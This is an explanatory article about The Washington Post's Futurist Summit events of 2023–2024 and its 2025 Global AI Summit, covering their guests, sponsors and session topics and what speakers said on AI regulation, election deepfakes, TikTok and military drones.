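# The Washington Post Futurist Summit: its speakers, themes and place in Washington's AI debate

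## What the summit is and when it was held

The Futurist Summit was a series of live interview events about artificial intelligence and other new technology. The Washington Post held three of them at its office in downtown Washington, on 26 October 2023, 21 March 2024 and 13 June 2024. Post journalists interviewed officials, executives and some of the industry's critics on stage, mostly one at a time and for about twenty minutes each, while a wider audience watched online. No later edition under that name has turned up. In September 2025 the Post held an AI event in New York under a new name, the Global AI Summit, and called it "inaugural".

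Washington Post Live, the newspaper's events arm, ran all three summits. It interviews public figures at live events, streams the interviews and publishes the results. The paper's note for the *Washington Post Live* podcast describes the unit as "the newsroom's live journalism platform", with events ranging from "one-on-one newsmaker interviews to in-depth multi-segment programs". The podcast started in 2018 and had roughly 1,700 episodes by the end of 2025, so the summits are a small part of the unit's output.

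In July 2018, before the summits began, The Washington Post brought Heather Wilson, then Secretary of the Air Force, to the same K Street address for an hour with the columnist David Ignatius (The Washington Post, 2018). Entry was free but required advance registration, and the Post streamed the conversation. The Futurist Summit kept roughly this format but lasted a morning or an afternoon, with many more guests and with meals.

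### How a summit day ran

Washington Post Live (2024) scheduled the March 2024 summit from breakfast at 8:00 a.m. to lunch at 1:15 p.m. Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, gave five minutes of opening remarks at 9:00. The first guest was Stefanie Tompkins, director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eleven more sessions of 15 to 25 minutes each followed, with no scheduled break before lunch.

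Eight of the twelve sessions had a single guest, so the interviewer was the only other person on stage who could challenge the guest's claims, and had perhaps twenty minutes to do it. A guest could set out a position and take some follow-up questions, but there was little time to go through a bill clause by clause or for two opponents to debate at length.

The summit included demonstrations as well as interviews. Geoffrey Fowler, the Post's technology columnist, demonstrated tools for detecting deepfakes, which are images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. He then interviewed the head of a company that makes such detection tools. Four Post reporters discussed the year's elections, and the morning closed with a demonstration of AI-powered drones. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and sponsored the summit, also mentioned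 interactive sessions for in-person attendees.

Washington Post Live (2024) moved the June summit to the afternoon, with lunch at 1:00, sessions from 2:00 to 5:30, and then a reception where guests could meet Post writers, get tips on AI from a help desk and have Ignatius sign a book. There were ten sessions this time, and the last two, on warfare and on cybersecurity, were the longest at half an hour each. Two reporters tried out the latest AI tools in front of the audience, and the opening interview, with the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, included an appearance by his AI-generated "digital twin".

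The timetables mix editorial sessions, in which Post journalists interview guests or present their own work, with segments from paying sponsors. The Post labels each of these segments "Content from" the sponsor, and someone other than a Post reporter leads it. In March, Mozilla's vice president for global policy spoke in one such segment with Kathleen Koch, whom the programme lists only as "Journalist". In June, Koch interviewed an executive from Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, and IBM's privacy chief talked with the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

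Sponsor segments took up a modest share of the time. Based on the printed times, excluding the opening remarks, Mozilla had 15 of the 250 minutes in March (6 per cent), and Nasdaq and IBM together had 30 of the 205 minutes in June (about 15 per cent).

People had to register to attend in person. The Post's pages for the summits list no ticket price, and it is unclear whether the paper turned anyone away. For the first summit, Washington Post Live published a separate online page with a link to the live stream and promised closed captions.

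The Post then published the sessions as transcripts and podcast episodes. Washington Post Live's *Reid Hoffman, Renee Wegrzyn & Regina Barzilay* (2024), the episode with Hoffman and two medical researchers, came out on 14 June, the day after the event. In March, Washington Post Live opened its podcast of the elections panel by announcing that the sponsor, Mozilla, presented the summit.

The Post entered the June edition for the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet, and it received a nomination. The Webby Awards' *The Futurist Summit* (2025) lists an executive producer, an editorial director and a senior producer from Washington Post Live first in the credits, followed by the columnists and reporters who appeared on stage.

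### The editions and their names

The registration page for the first summit invited people to "a timely summit" on the promise, risks and future of AI, at 9:00 on Thursday 26 October, but did not name the event (Washington Post Live, 2023). The name comes from the transcripts. The Post headed one of them, which survives in a copy sent to a mailing list, "The Futurist Summit: Lessons of the Last Decade with Meredith Whittaker & Frances Haugen". "Lessons of the Last Decade" looks like the title of that one conversation, between Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research. Judging by Washington Post Live's *The Futurist Summit* (2023), the official title was simply "The Futurist Summit". The two editions of 2024 had subtitles, "The New Age of Tech" in March and "The Age of AI" in June.

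The Post also ran shorter programmes on AI around these three days. On 16 October 2023, ten days before the first summit, Washington Post Live streamed conversations about AI and the American economy with Representative Don Beyer and two other guests. Beyer returned on 6 February 2024 for a programme that also featured Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology (Washington Post Live, 2024). On 12 March, nine days before the second summit, Washington Post Live held a programme on regulation with a member of the European Parliament and a former chief executive of IBM.

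Whether these three programmes count as part of the series depends on how much weight one gives the word "futurist", which appears in the web addresses of their registration pages but not in the invitations themselves. Office shorthand could explain that, but it is a less likely explanation for a fourth programme, on 14 May 2024, because Washington Post Live (2024) told listeners in the podcast note that the conversations came from "The Futurist" event. "The Futurist" was most likely a running brand for the Post's technology interviews, with the summits as its main events.

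| Date | Event | Place | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | Programme on AI and the economy | Online | Siemens |
| 26 October 2023 | The Futurist Summit | K Street, Washington, and online | IBM, Intel |
| 6 February 2024 | Programme on the path ahead for AI | Online | TechNet, a technology trade group |
| 12 March 2024 | Programme on AI regulation | Online | EY, an accounting and consulting firm |
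| 21 March 2024 | The Futurist Summit: The New Age of Tech | K Street, Washington, and online | Mozilla |
| 14 May 2024 | "The Futurist" event | Unclear | Unclear |
| 13 June 2024 | The Futurist Summit: The Age of AI | K Street, Washington, and online | IBM, Nasdaq |
| 23 September 2025 | Global AI Summit | Nasdaq, New York, and online | University of Maryland |

The summit was held once in 2023 and twice in 2024, with the two 2024 editions less than three months apart. All three took place within eight months, and the summit appears not to have been held since.

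The Washington Post probably did not hold another half-day Futurist Summit after 13 June 2024. Each known summit has a registration page, at least one sponsor, and transcripts or podcasts on record, and nothing similar has surfaced for a later date. The *Washington Post Live* podcast's episode list for March to December 2025 also has no title containing "Futurist", but this is weaker evidence. The June 2024 episode with Hoffman has the word only in the note below its title, and some 2025 episodes, such as "America's quest for tech dominance" in March, would have fitted the old brand. The list also doesn't cover the second half of 2024. A single interview under the "Futurist" name may well have taken place since the June 2024 summit.

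### The Global AI Summit of 2025

The Post held its next large AI event on Tuesday 23 September 2025 at Nasdaq's headquarters in New York. It was shorter than the 2024 summits. *Washington Post Global AI Summit* (2025), a notice from the University of Maryland's Baltimore County campus (UMBC), listed it as running from 3:00 to 5:00 in the afternoon, free to attend in person or online. The University of Maryland was the presenting sponsor, and its report, *Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All*, claimed a live and streaming audience "of thousands" without giving a breakdown. Guests included the head of the International Monetary Fund, a senior Google executive and an adviser to the Vatican on AI.

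The Post did not present the event as a successor to the Futurist Summit. It titled the podcast *Conversations from The Washington Post's inaugural Global AI Summit* (Washington Post Live, 2025), and "inaugural" would be an odd word for the fourth event in a series. The university's advance notice, Maryland Today's *UMD to Serve as Presenting Sponsor of Washington Post's Global AI Summit*, also called the summit "inaugural" and did not mention an earlier one.

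In practice, much stayed the same. Washington Post Live again published the conversations, and Ignatius and Hoffman returned as interviewer and guest. Nasdaq, a sponsor in June 2024, now provided the venue.

In one change to the format, Luiza Savage, editorial director of WP Intelligence, the Post's own analysis service for professional readers, interviewed the sponsor's two representatives, the university's president and the director of its AI institute. Outsiders like Koch had hosted the sponsors' segments at the 2024 summits.

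As of early December 2026 there is no sign of a second Global AI Summit.

### The 2026 layoffs and WP Intelligence

On 4 February 2026 the Post, which runs the summit, moved to cut a third of its workforce at the behest of its owner, Jeff Bezos, as Folkenflik reported in *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (2026). The executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that the paper needed "a strategic reset" to compete in the era of AI. The Post closed its sports section, several foreign bureaus and its books coverage, according to Bauder (2026), in *Jeff Bezos' mass layoffs at the Washington Post*. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) named the technology policy reporter Eva Dou, who was on the summit's June 2024 panel about which countries lead in AI, among those laid off.

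It is unclear how the cuts affected Washington Post Live. According to TechRepublic's *Restructuring in the AI Era* (2026), the Post was rebuilding around subscriptions, events and AI tools, which would suggest that management still wanted some kind of events business. The podcast suggests otherwise, since its newest episode as of July 2026 was from 19 December 2025.

But the podcast was already declining before the job cuts. The last two entries in The Washington Post's *Washington Post Live* run for six seconds each, and their notes are still invitations to events on 4 and 9 December that had already happened when the entries were posted. A feed in that state could stop updating while the events continued, so the lack of new entries is weak evidence that the unit has closed.

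WP Intelligence has been building its own events business for a different audience. In *Editorial Director, WP Intelligence*, an advertisement for someone to run the service day to day, the Post described a new professional subscription division that would offer senior executives and policymakers analysis, data and "private convenings and roundtable discussions". The Post also listed "chats, briefings and events" with readers among the duties of the division's AI newsletter writer.

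Yun-Hee Kim, who interviewed investors at both of the 2024 summits as a technology editor, is now the deputy editor of WP Intelligence. According to the Milken Institute speaker biography *Yun-Hee Kim*, the job includes overseeing two daily newsletters, one on AI and one on health care policy, and hosting editorial events. Anyone could watch Kim's June 2024 interview with the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee online, while the private sessions that WP Intelligence advertises are for people whose employers can pay for a professional subscription.

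## Who was invited and what they were asked about

The Post booked 28 different outside guests for the editorial sessions of its three summits: seven for October 2023, fourteen for March 2024 and seven for June 2024. Seven of the 28 were serving US officials or lawmakers, and eleven were company executives or investors. The other ten came from non-profits, universities, a union, the press and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), or had retired from public office.

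### The guest lists

For the first summit, Washington Post Live (2023) announced Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House's science and technology office; Gita Gopinath, second in command at the IMF; and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, which prepares the data that other companies use to train their models. The other three speakers were critics of the industry: Whittaker of Signal; Haugen, who had by then co-founded the non-profit Beyond the Screen; and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI.

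The March 2024 list was twice as long and leaned much more towards business. Washington Post Live (2024) lists Tompkins of DARPA first, followed by Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, shared a session. Pat Gelsinger, the chief executive of Intel, discussed chips. The other business guests were the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja, Brian Rolapp of the National Football League, Adam Bry of the drone maker Skydio, Rijul Gupta of the deepfake-detection company Deep Media, Sarah Herrlinger of Apple, and Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes, which makes an app for people who are blind or have low vision. David Tatel, a retired judge, joined Herrlinger and Buckley to discuss technology and disability. José-Marie Griffiths, a university president, and Amanda Ballantyne, of the AFL-CIO union federation, discussed jobs.

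In June, Washington Post Live (2024) listed Hoffman first among the guests. Kai-Fu Lee came as the head of 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that builds language models. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who runs the news site Rappler, spoke about elections. Renee Wegrzyn, director of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, and Regina Barzilay, a professor of AI and health at MIT, shared the session on medicine. The last two guests were Mark Milley, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Jen Easterly, director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

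### How the count works

Speakers are grouped by the main job the Post printed beside their names. "Officials" includes anyone who held federal office or a seat in Congress at the time, "companies" includes anyone who worked for a business or an investment firm, and "others" includes everyone else. The count excludes Post staff and speakers in sponsor segments.

| | Serving US officials and lawmakers | Company executives and investors | Others | Total |
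|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| March 2024 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| June 2024 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 7 | 11 | 10 | 28 |
| Recording found | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |

Three people are hard to classify. Rolapp counts as a company executive, though the NFL is a league of clubs rather than an ordinary company. Whittaker counts as "other" because a non-profit foundation owns Signal, and Ressa does because the Post introduced her as a journalist, but both run organisations with products and staff. Depending on how these three are classified, the company column could total 10 to 13. The officials column is less uncertain. Ballantyne is not counted there because her job was at the union federation, though she also sat on a federal advisory committee on AI. Adding Milley and Tatel, who had both left public office, would bring the column to nine.

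These lists are advance programmes, so they show whom the Post expected to attend. The Washington Post Live podcast confirms that all seven October 2023 guests appeared, as the titles of episodes published on 26 and 27 October name each of them. The Post also released recordings of all seven June guests.

The record for March is less complete, with recordings of seven of the fourteen guests: Tompkins and Makanju, in Washington Post Live's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju* (2024); the two senators and Gelsinger, in Washington Post Live's *Sen. Mark Warner, Sen. Todd Young, and Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger* (2024); and Rolapp and Taneja, in Washington Post Live's *What's Next* (2024). No recording has turned up for the other seven, who were listed for the sessions on deepfakes, jobs, disability and drones. They probably did attend, since seven last-minute cancellations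 would be odd, but the printed programme is the only evidence. The 21 guests with recordings split evenly, seven to a column, so companies lead in the full count only because it includes people whose attendance is unconfirmed.

The registration pages also contain outdated listings, evidently because the Post's staff reused old pages without clearing them out. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, who is from the March lineup, appears on both June pages with a session at noon, an hour before the doors opened. The online version of the June page, by Washington Post Live, still has the entire March agenda below the June speakers, so counting every name on it would roughly triple the number of June guests. That page also omits Hoffman, the opening guest, and includes the note "additional speakers to be announced", so the Post seems to have added him late. The October pages list a chef from a December 2022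 event on trust in science.

### Few guests from AI labs

Only three of the summit's 28 guests came from developers of general-purpose models, which can write, answer questions and do many other tasks. They were Makanju of OpenAI, Inflection AI co-founder Hoffman, and Lee of 01.AI. Makanju worked on policy. Hoffman and Lee were founders, but the Post also introduced both as investors.

A looser definition would also include Scale AI, Deep Media and Skydio, which sold AI products or services. Apple would count too because it had its own AI research, although Herrlinger was there to discuss accessibility. IBM also builds language models, but its privacy chief, Christina Montgomery, spoke in sponsor segments.

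None of the three lists included the chief executives of the best-known labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google did appear in the introduction to the March summit's elections panel, apparently in video clips. Neither was on the programme, but the moderator, Elahe Izadi, told the panel that "we saw" them in the introduction. Washington Post Live recorded the exchange.

Even fewer guests were researchers. Barzilay, the only guest the Post billed as an AI academic, spoke about medicine. Griffiths also came from a university, but as its head, and had served on a national commission on AI and security. Nobody came as a specialist in making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

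### The subjects

The Post printed a description of every session at its two 2024 summits, so the time planned for each subject can be added up. The table below assigns each of the 19 editorial sessions to one subject.

| Main subject | Sessions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| War and cybersecurity | Tompkins; Bry; Milley; Easterly | 100 |
| Elections and deepfakes | Gupta; Post reporters; Ressa | 70 |
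| General outlook and investment | Makanju; Taneja; Hoffman | 65 |
| Medicine and disability | Tatel, Herrlinger and Buckley; Wegrzyn and Barzilay | 45 |
| Competition with China and others | Lee; Post reporters | 30 |
| Regulation | Warner and Young | 25 |
| Jobs | Griffiths and Ballantyne | 20 |
| Chips | Gelsinger | 20 |
| Sports and streaming | Rolapp | 20 |
| Trying out AI tools | Post reporters | 15 |

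War and cybersecurity took up about a quarter of the 410 minutes, more than any other theme, and a third of the editorial time in June. But this count includes Tompkins's session, which was partly about innovation in general. Counting it under the general outlook instead would put that theme ahead by 85 minutes to 80. Bry's session dealt with drones in Ukraine and in the war between Israel and Hamas. Ignatius was to ask Milley about the battlefield and the ethics of war, and Easterly about AI as a threat to computer security.

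Elections came up at both 2024 summits because nearly half of the world's population would be going to the polls that year, as Izadi told the March audience. In March the Post had Fowler demonstrate deepfakes, then turned to its own reporters. In June it gave Ressa a 25-minute session of her own on AI and democracy.

China was a bigger theme than its 30 minutes suggest, because it also came up in sessions on other subjects. The programme listed Warner and Young as discussing American competitiveness, whether Chinese-owned TikTok threatened national security, and attempts in Congress to regulate AI. If the table counted their session under competition, it would have no editorial session mainly about regulation.

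That is partly because the count covers only the two 2024 summits. The Post titled its October 2023 recording of Schumer "Regulating the AI Age", and regulation was also discussed more in the Post's smaller programmes under the Futurist brand. In February 2024, Washington Post Live announced Beyer, a Democrat, and Marcus Molinaro, a Republican, for a programme about governments racing to set limits on AI. At the May event, Roberto Viola, a senior digital official at the European Commission, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, discussed the EU's AI Act.

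Sessions on jobs followed a similar pattern. There was one in March and none in June, but the Post had already held its online programme on AI and the economy in October 2023. It returned to the subject on 2 October 2024 with an hour-long webinar featuring the MIT economist David Autor. Washington Post Live's *The Futurist* (2024) advertised the webinar as "What's Next with AI". The Post was therefore still using the Futurist name more than three months after the last summit, though in a much smaller format.

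No one seems to have come mainly to discuss loss of control, the possibility of people becoming unable to correct or stop an advanced AI system. None of the 22 session descriptions for 2024, including those for sponsor segments, mentions it. The Post called the last part of the June programme "Balancing Innovation & Safety", but it consisted of an IBM segment on open innovation, then Milley on war and Easterly on cybersecurity.

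The October 2023 summit is harder to judge, because the Post's pages for that day list the speakers but not the sessions, and the wording of the invitation could cover almost anything. Whittaker did bring up superintelligence to dismiss it, according to Washington Post Live, but she and Haugen were there to discuss the lessons of the previous decade. Their interviewer asked whether Congress would do better on AI than it had on social media.

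Washington was discussing loss of control and other extreme risks at the time. Six weeks after his interview at the Post, Schumer opened the eighth of the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings to prepare AI legislation. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) told the participants that they would discuss the long-term risks of AI and "preventing doomsday scenarios", with an hour for the risks and another for possible solutions. Young helped to organise the forum. The Post had Young on stage in March and could have built a session around the same question, but it asked him and Warner about bipartisan regulation, competitiveness and TikTok.

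### The sponsors' speakers

One of the twelve sessions in March 2024 was a sponsor segment, as were two of the ten in June. The Post listed two sponsor speakers for October 2023, Montgomery of IBM and Melvin Greer, Intel's chief data scientist. Each presumably had a segment, but there is no timetable to confirm it.

Montgomery returned for IBM in June and was the only outside speaker, apart from the moderator Koch, to appear at more than one summit. IBM's segment that day had a second speaker, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, whom the Post also listed under "Content from IBM". The sponsors therefore filled six speaking places across the three summits with five people.

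All three 2024 segments were about policy. Griffin's covered "the shifting terrain of AI policy debates" and the lessons of the browser wars. John Zecca of Nasdaq was to set out principles for "balanced and effective" regulation, and IBM used its segment to argue that open innovation helps safety, competition and security. The topics advertised for these 45 minutes had more to do with what companies wanted from lawmakers than those for most of the editorial programme.

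Intel appeared in both sponsored and editorial sessions. It sponsored the October 2023 summit and provided Greer as a speaker. In March 2024, when Mozilla was the sponsor, a Post editor interviewed Gelsinger as an editorial guest. He was clearly newsworthy then because the federal government was supporting Intel's chip production, which the recording covers.

A sponsor's segment could also feature a public official. At the February 2024 programme, Anna Eshoo, then a member of Congress, spoke in a segment from the trade group TechNet with its chief executive. Eshoo is not in the tally because the programme was not one of the three summits, and the rule on sponsor segments would have excluded her anyway.

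### The 2025 line-up

The Global AI Summit of September 2025 had a more international group of speakers. Ignatius interviewed Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, about the world economy and work. Hoffman came back, this time with the cancer scientist Siddhartha Mukherjee, to talk about their new AI health company and the future of scientific discovery. Speakers from the Vatican, the United Nations and Kenya then held a round table on the digital divide, everyday life and trust. The University of Maryland identified the Vatican's adviser as Paolo Benanti, a priest.

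The known guests included no serving US official, whereas every Futurist Summit had at least two. Missing evidence is unlikely to explain this, because the two recordings The Washington Post released total about 110 minutes, nearly the planned length of the whole event.

The subjects also changed. UMBC (2025) listed the summit's themes as the economy, the workforce, education, health and humanity. Jobs and medicine, which had one editorial session each in 2024, were now the subjects of two of the main conversations. Elections, chips and war were no longer among the advertised themes. The lack of a national vote in the United States in 2025 easily explains the absence of elections, but the wars in Ukraine and Gaza were still going on, and Ignatius, who had interviewed both Milley and Easterly in 2024, was on stage for much of the afternoon.

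## What speakers said about AI risk and regulation

Most of the speakers whose remarks survive thought AI needed safeguards, but they disagreed about whether to rely on companies and politicians to restrain themselves. Schumer and Easterly argued that voluntary promises would fail and that Congress had to act, while Makanju mostly described what OpenAI was doing voluntarily. Congress has since passed very little of what Schumer and Easterly wanted.

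### Schumer and the AI Insight Forums

Schumer spoke at the Post on 26 October 2023, partway through the nine private AI Insight Forums. He had announced them in June, saying that ordinary committee hearings were not enough. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) covers the series from September to December and lists who attended. Each forum had a theme, such as copyright or national security, and brought together senators, executives, academics, campaigners and union leaders. Of the 127 participants in the first seven forums, 13 came from unions.

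The second forum, on innovation, took place two days before the summit. The Hill's *Schumer*, a news report on the Post interview, quotes Schumer as saying that "the minimum number that was talked about was $32 billion" and that even the Republicans in the room agreed.

The forum's attendees were likely to favour spending. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Steve Case, the head of the payments company Stripe and an executive from the chipmaker Micron. Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO also attended. In May 2024 Schumer and his three co-hosts, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI policy, which recommended to committees that at least $32 billion a year go to non-military AI research. A national commission on AI had already recommended that figure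 in 2021, before the forum. Congress has not adopted the target.

Schumer also told the Post that the United States was ahead of China on AI, "but the gap is narrowing", and that China would overtake it "if we don't do anything". He cited experts at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies but gave no measure of the gap, so the first claim is hard to check. The warning looks too strong so far. The best public models in late 2026 are still American, with Chinese ones some months behind, even though Congress did little. The executive branch did more, such as restricting exports of advanced chips.

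Schumer's point about legislation has held up better. When President Biden was about to issue an executive order on AI, Schumer said that "everyone admits the only real answer is legislative", according to The Hill. Biden signed the order four days later. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A statute would have been much harder to undo, but as of early December 2026 Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety.

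Three weeks before Schumer's interview, The Washington Times (2023) quoted Warner as saying, "I don't think we will do holistic AI regulation short-term."

The forums discussed extreme risks in more depth than the summit's sessions did. Schumer opened the eighth, in December, by giving each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they assigned to a disastrous and a good outcome from AI that matches human abilities across the board. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a p(doom) in the double digits. Others said zero. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller's publication that the zeros came almost entirely from people with a financial interest, and that nobody claimed to know how to solve the problem. After the last forum, Rounds said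 it was time for the committees to step in.

### A fake Schumer and the election bills

At the October summit, Fowler used AI to imitate Schumer's face and voice. The results included pictures of the senator endorsing Spider-Man for president, according to FedScoop's *Schumer endorses guardrails for AI use in elections, considers candidate pledge*. Fowler said making all of it live on stage would take only minutes, and asked what someone who really wanted to disrupt democracy could do.

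The demonstration showed that a journalist could make such a fake quickly, but it did not test whether fakes change votes. The example was a Spider-Man campaign, which nobody would have believed was real.

Fowler had also proposed in his column that candidates pledge to label AI-generated material and not to use AI to misrepresent opponents or confuse people about how to vote. Schumer thought most candidates might sign, but that the rest "will drive us to a lower common denominator", because a pledge gives an advantage to candidates who aren't bound by it. He wanted "government-imposed guardrails" and said lawmakers "may have to move the most quickly" on elections.

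Congress did not act in time for the 2024 election. The most prominent proposal, from Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons and Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, would have banned deceptive AI-generated content in political advertising. Schumer did not tell the Post whether he supported it. The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but the full Senate never passed it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The deepfake law that Congress passed in 2025 deals with intimate images published without consent.

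Young argued that autumn that existing law could handle many of the fears about AI, according to The Washington Times, though he too saw elections as a priority. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned Biden voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls already covered AI-generated voices, which partly supports Young's argument. However, the ruling doesn't cover fake videos on social media.

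### OpenAI and the Munich accord

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to work together against deceptive AI content in elections. At the Post's summit that March, Makanju cited the accord as evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. Mozilla's *6 takeaways from The Washington Post Futurist Tech Summit in D.C* quotes her as saying that four billion people would be voting that year and that OpenAI worked "to ensure that our tools are not used to deceive people".

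Makanju distinguished between making AI content and distributing it. OpenAI could refuse a request or investigate an account that broke its rules, but finished fakes spread through social media run by other companies. OpenAI therefore needed those companies' cooperation, and Makanju called the problem "a whole of society issue". This is a fair description of how fakes spread, but it also moves some of the responsibility away from the company that makes the tool. The quoted remarks include no target or penalty that an outsider could use to judge OpenAI's efforts.

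Warner, who had been in Munich when the companies signed the accord, was less impressed. Later that spring, he called it voluntary and said he was "not putting a whole lot of solace in this", in a clip kept by the broadcast archive Grabien as *Warner*.

### TikTok

Warner and Young spent much of their session on TikTok. Eight days earlier, the House had voted 352–65 for a bill that would force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Warner worried that Chinese intelligence could obtain users' data. According to Mozilla, he did not mind whether the buyer was American, British or Brazilian, as long as it was not from a country that US law names as an adversary. Young had not written a bill on TikTok but supported the general aim, saying that China had "weaponized our economic interdependence".

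Later that day Cat Zakrzewski, a Post technology policy reporter, described the politics around TikTok. The app had sent its users pop-up messages telling them to contact Congress, and congressional aides told her that they had to shut down their phone lines. Biden's campaign had joined TikTok even though Biden wanted ByteDance to sell it.

In this rare case, lawmakers on the Post's stage soon got the law they were discussing. Warner made the argument again on the Senate floor just before the Senate passed the bill as part of a foreign aid package. The Senate Commerce Committee published the exchange as *Cantwell, Warner Outline Threats Posed by Foreign Adversaries’ Weaponization of Americans’ Data*. Biden signed the bill on 24 April 2024, less than five weeks after the summit. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. TikTok's American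 business only passed to a new joint venture in January 2026, and ByteDance kept a minority stake.

### The deepfake detector

Gupta said on stage with Fowler in March that Deep Media's software checks photographs for faults in wrinkles and reflections, recordings for patterns in the sound wave, and video for odd movements of the face and lips. He called fake audio "uniquely dangerous".

At the start of the presentation, the audience watched two video clips, one real and one made with OpenAI's technology, and guessed which was fake. Most people got it right. So did the software, which gave the fake a score of 100 out of 100.

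That one correct answer is very little evidence of the detector's accuracy. A detector that was right half the time would pass such a test half the time, and a program that called every clip a fake would always pass. The score of 100 was the software's own rating of that clip, not a measure of how often such ratings are correct. The clip was also fairly easy, since most of the audience spotted it unaided.

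False alarms matter most in practice because most clips are real. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real clips, and that 10 in every 1,000 clips are fake. It will flag nine or ten fakes and about fifty real clips, so roughly five out of six alarms will be wrong. Judging Deep Media's product would require both error rates, measured on a large set of clips that the company had not chosen, including fakes from tools it had not seen before. Gupta said that generative AI companies, governments and journalists also had to help.

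### Critics of the companies

At the first summit, Whittaker, Haugen and Revanur criticized the industry, and Whittaker dismissed talk of superintelligence. In March 2024, much of the criticism came from the Post's own reporters, on the elections panel that Washington Post Live recorded.

Zakrzewski said that social media companies had cut the teams that fought disinformation just as they faced more elections than ever, and that Republican lawsuits had discouraged officials and researchers from working on the problem. Sarah Ellison thought that companies could in theory identify most deepfakes but lacked the will, partly because they would then have to decide what counts as satire, since a fake of Biden drooling, for example, might be no different from a cartoon.

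Pranshu Verma was more worried that politicians could dismiss real recordings as fake once people know that AI can fake anything, an effect known as the "liar's dividend". Verma cited Trump, who had called an advertisement showing his real gaffes AI-generated. Politicians in Taiwan and India had also blamed AI for embarrassing recordings, and Verma said nobody knew whether the Taiwanese footage was real. A better detector would help only if voters believed it, and Gupta's demonstration did not address that problem.

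Zakrzewski said she was waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on how far officials could communicate with social media companies about misinformation. In June 2024 the court threw out the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding the main free speech question.

Griffin, speaking in a segment Mozilla paid for, asked what the point of AI was if it stayed with a handful of companies "thinking about their bottom line". The criticism was sharper than anything on record from the executives in the editorial sessions, though Mozilla competes with some of the companies Griffin criticized.

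Ressa returned to the subject of elections in June. The summary of Washington Post Live's *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa on how AI could impact elections and democracy* (2024) quotes her as saying that "Americans are really not prepared" for the presidential election that November. Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result, but that doesn't settle whether Americans were prepared, because they may have been lucky.

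### Drones and robotic armies

Bry faced some of the toughest recorded questions at any of the summits. Jonathan Capehart, a Post associate editor, interviewed him in March, and the session is on the same recording as the elections panel. Recordings therefore exist for at least 22 of the 28 outside guests, not 21.

Hundreds of Skydio's drones were then in Ukraine. Bry said prosecutors had used them to make 3D models of more than 100 civilian buildings hit by Russian attacks, as evidence of war crimes. When Capehart asked how he reconciled his products with the ethics of drone warfare, Bry answered that Skydio made drones for surveillance, not ones that carry explosives. But he conceded that gathering information was "still part of the kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, and that increasingly automated weapons raise "tricky questions".

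Capehart then noted that police body cameras had sometimes been switched off or broken when officers shot someone, and asked whether the same could happen with drones. Bry said that Skydio's system uploaded video to a digital evidence store and that there were "good controls in place". He added that the best police departments publish their footage and that voters can remove an elected sheriff. A recording could still be missing despite these measures, and critics are presumably worried about departments other than the best ones.

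In June, Milley forecast that within 10 to 15 years "sophisticated militaries" such as those of the United States, Russia and China would "become robotic", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He spoke of "a pilot-less Air Force, a sailor-less Navy, a crew-less tank", but added that the change would not be 100 per cent and that there would still be pilots, sailors and soldiers.

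It is too early to judge Milley's forecast about robotic forces, because its deadline falls between 2034 and 2039. It will be hard to judge even then, because he did not say what share of a force would have to be robotic. The war in Ukraine supports part of the forecast. Bry, who had been there two weeks before his interview, said the Ukrainians were using more than 10,000 drones a month. However, armies can buy enormous numbers of drones and still need pilots. In one of the main Ukrainian methods of attack Bry described, a person wearing goggles flies each drone to its target.

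Milley concluded that the country that made the best military use of AI would have a decisive advantage, and that it should be the United States. Bry had made a similar argument about drones, saying that America could not stop other countries from developing them, so it had to move as fast as possible.

### Easterly on voluntary commitments

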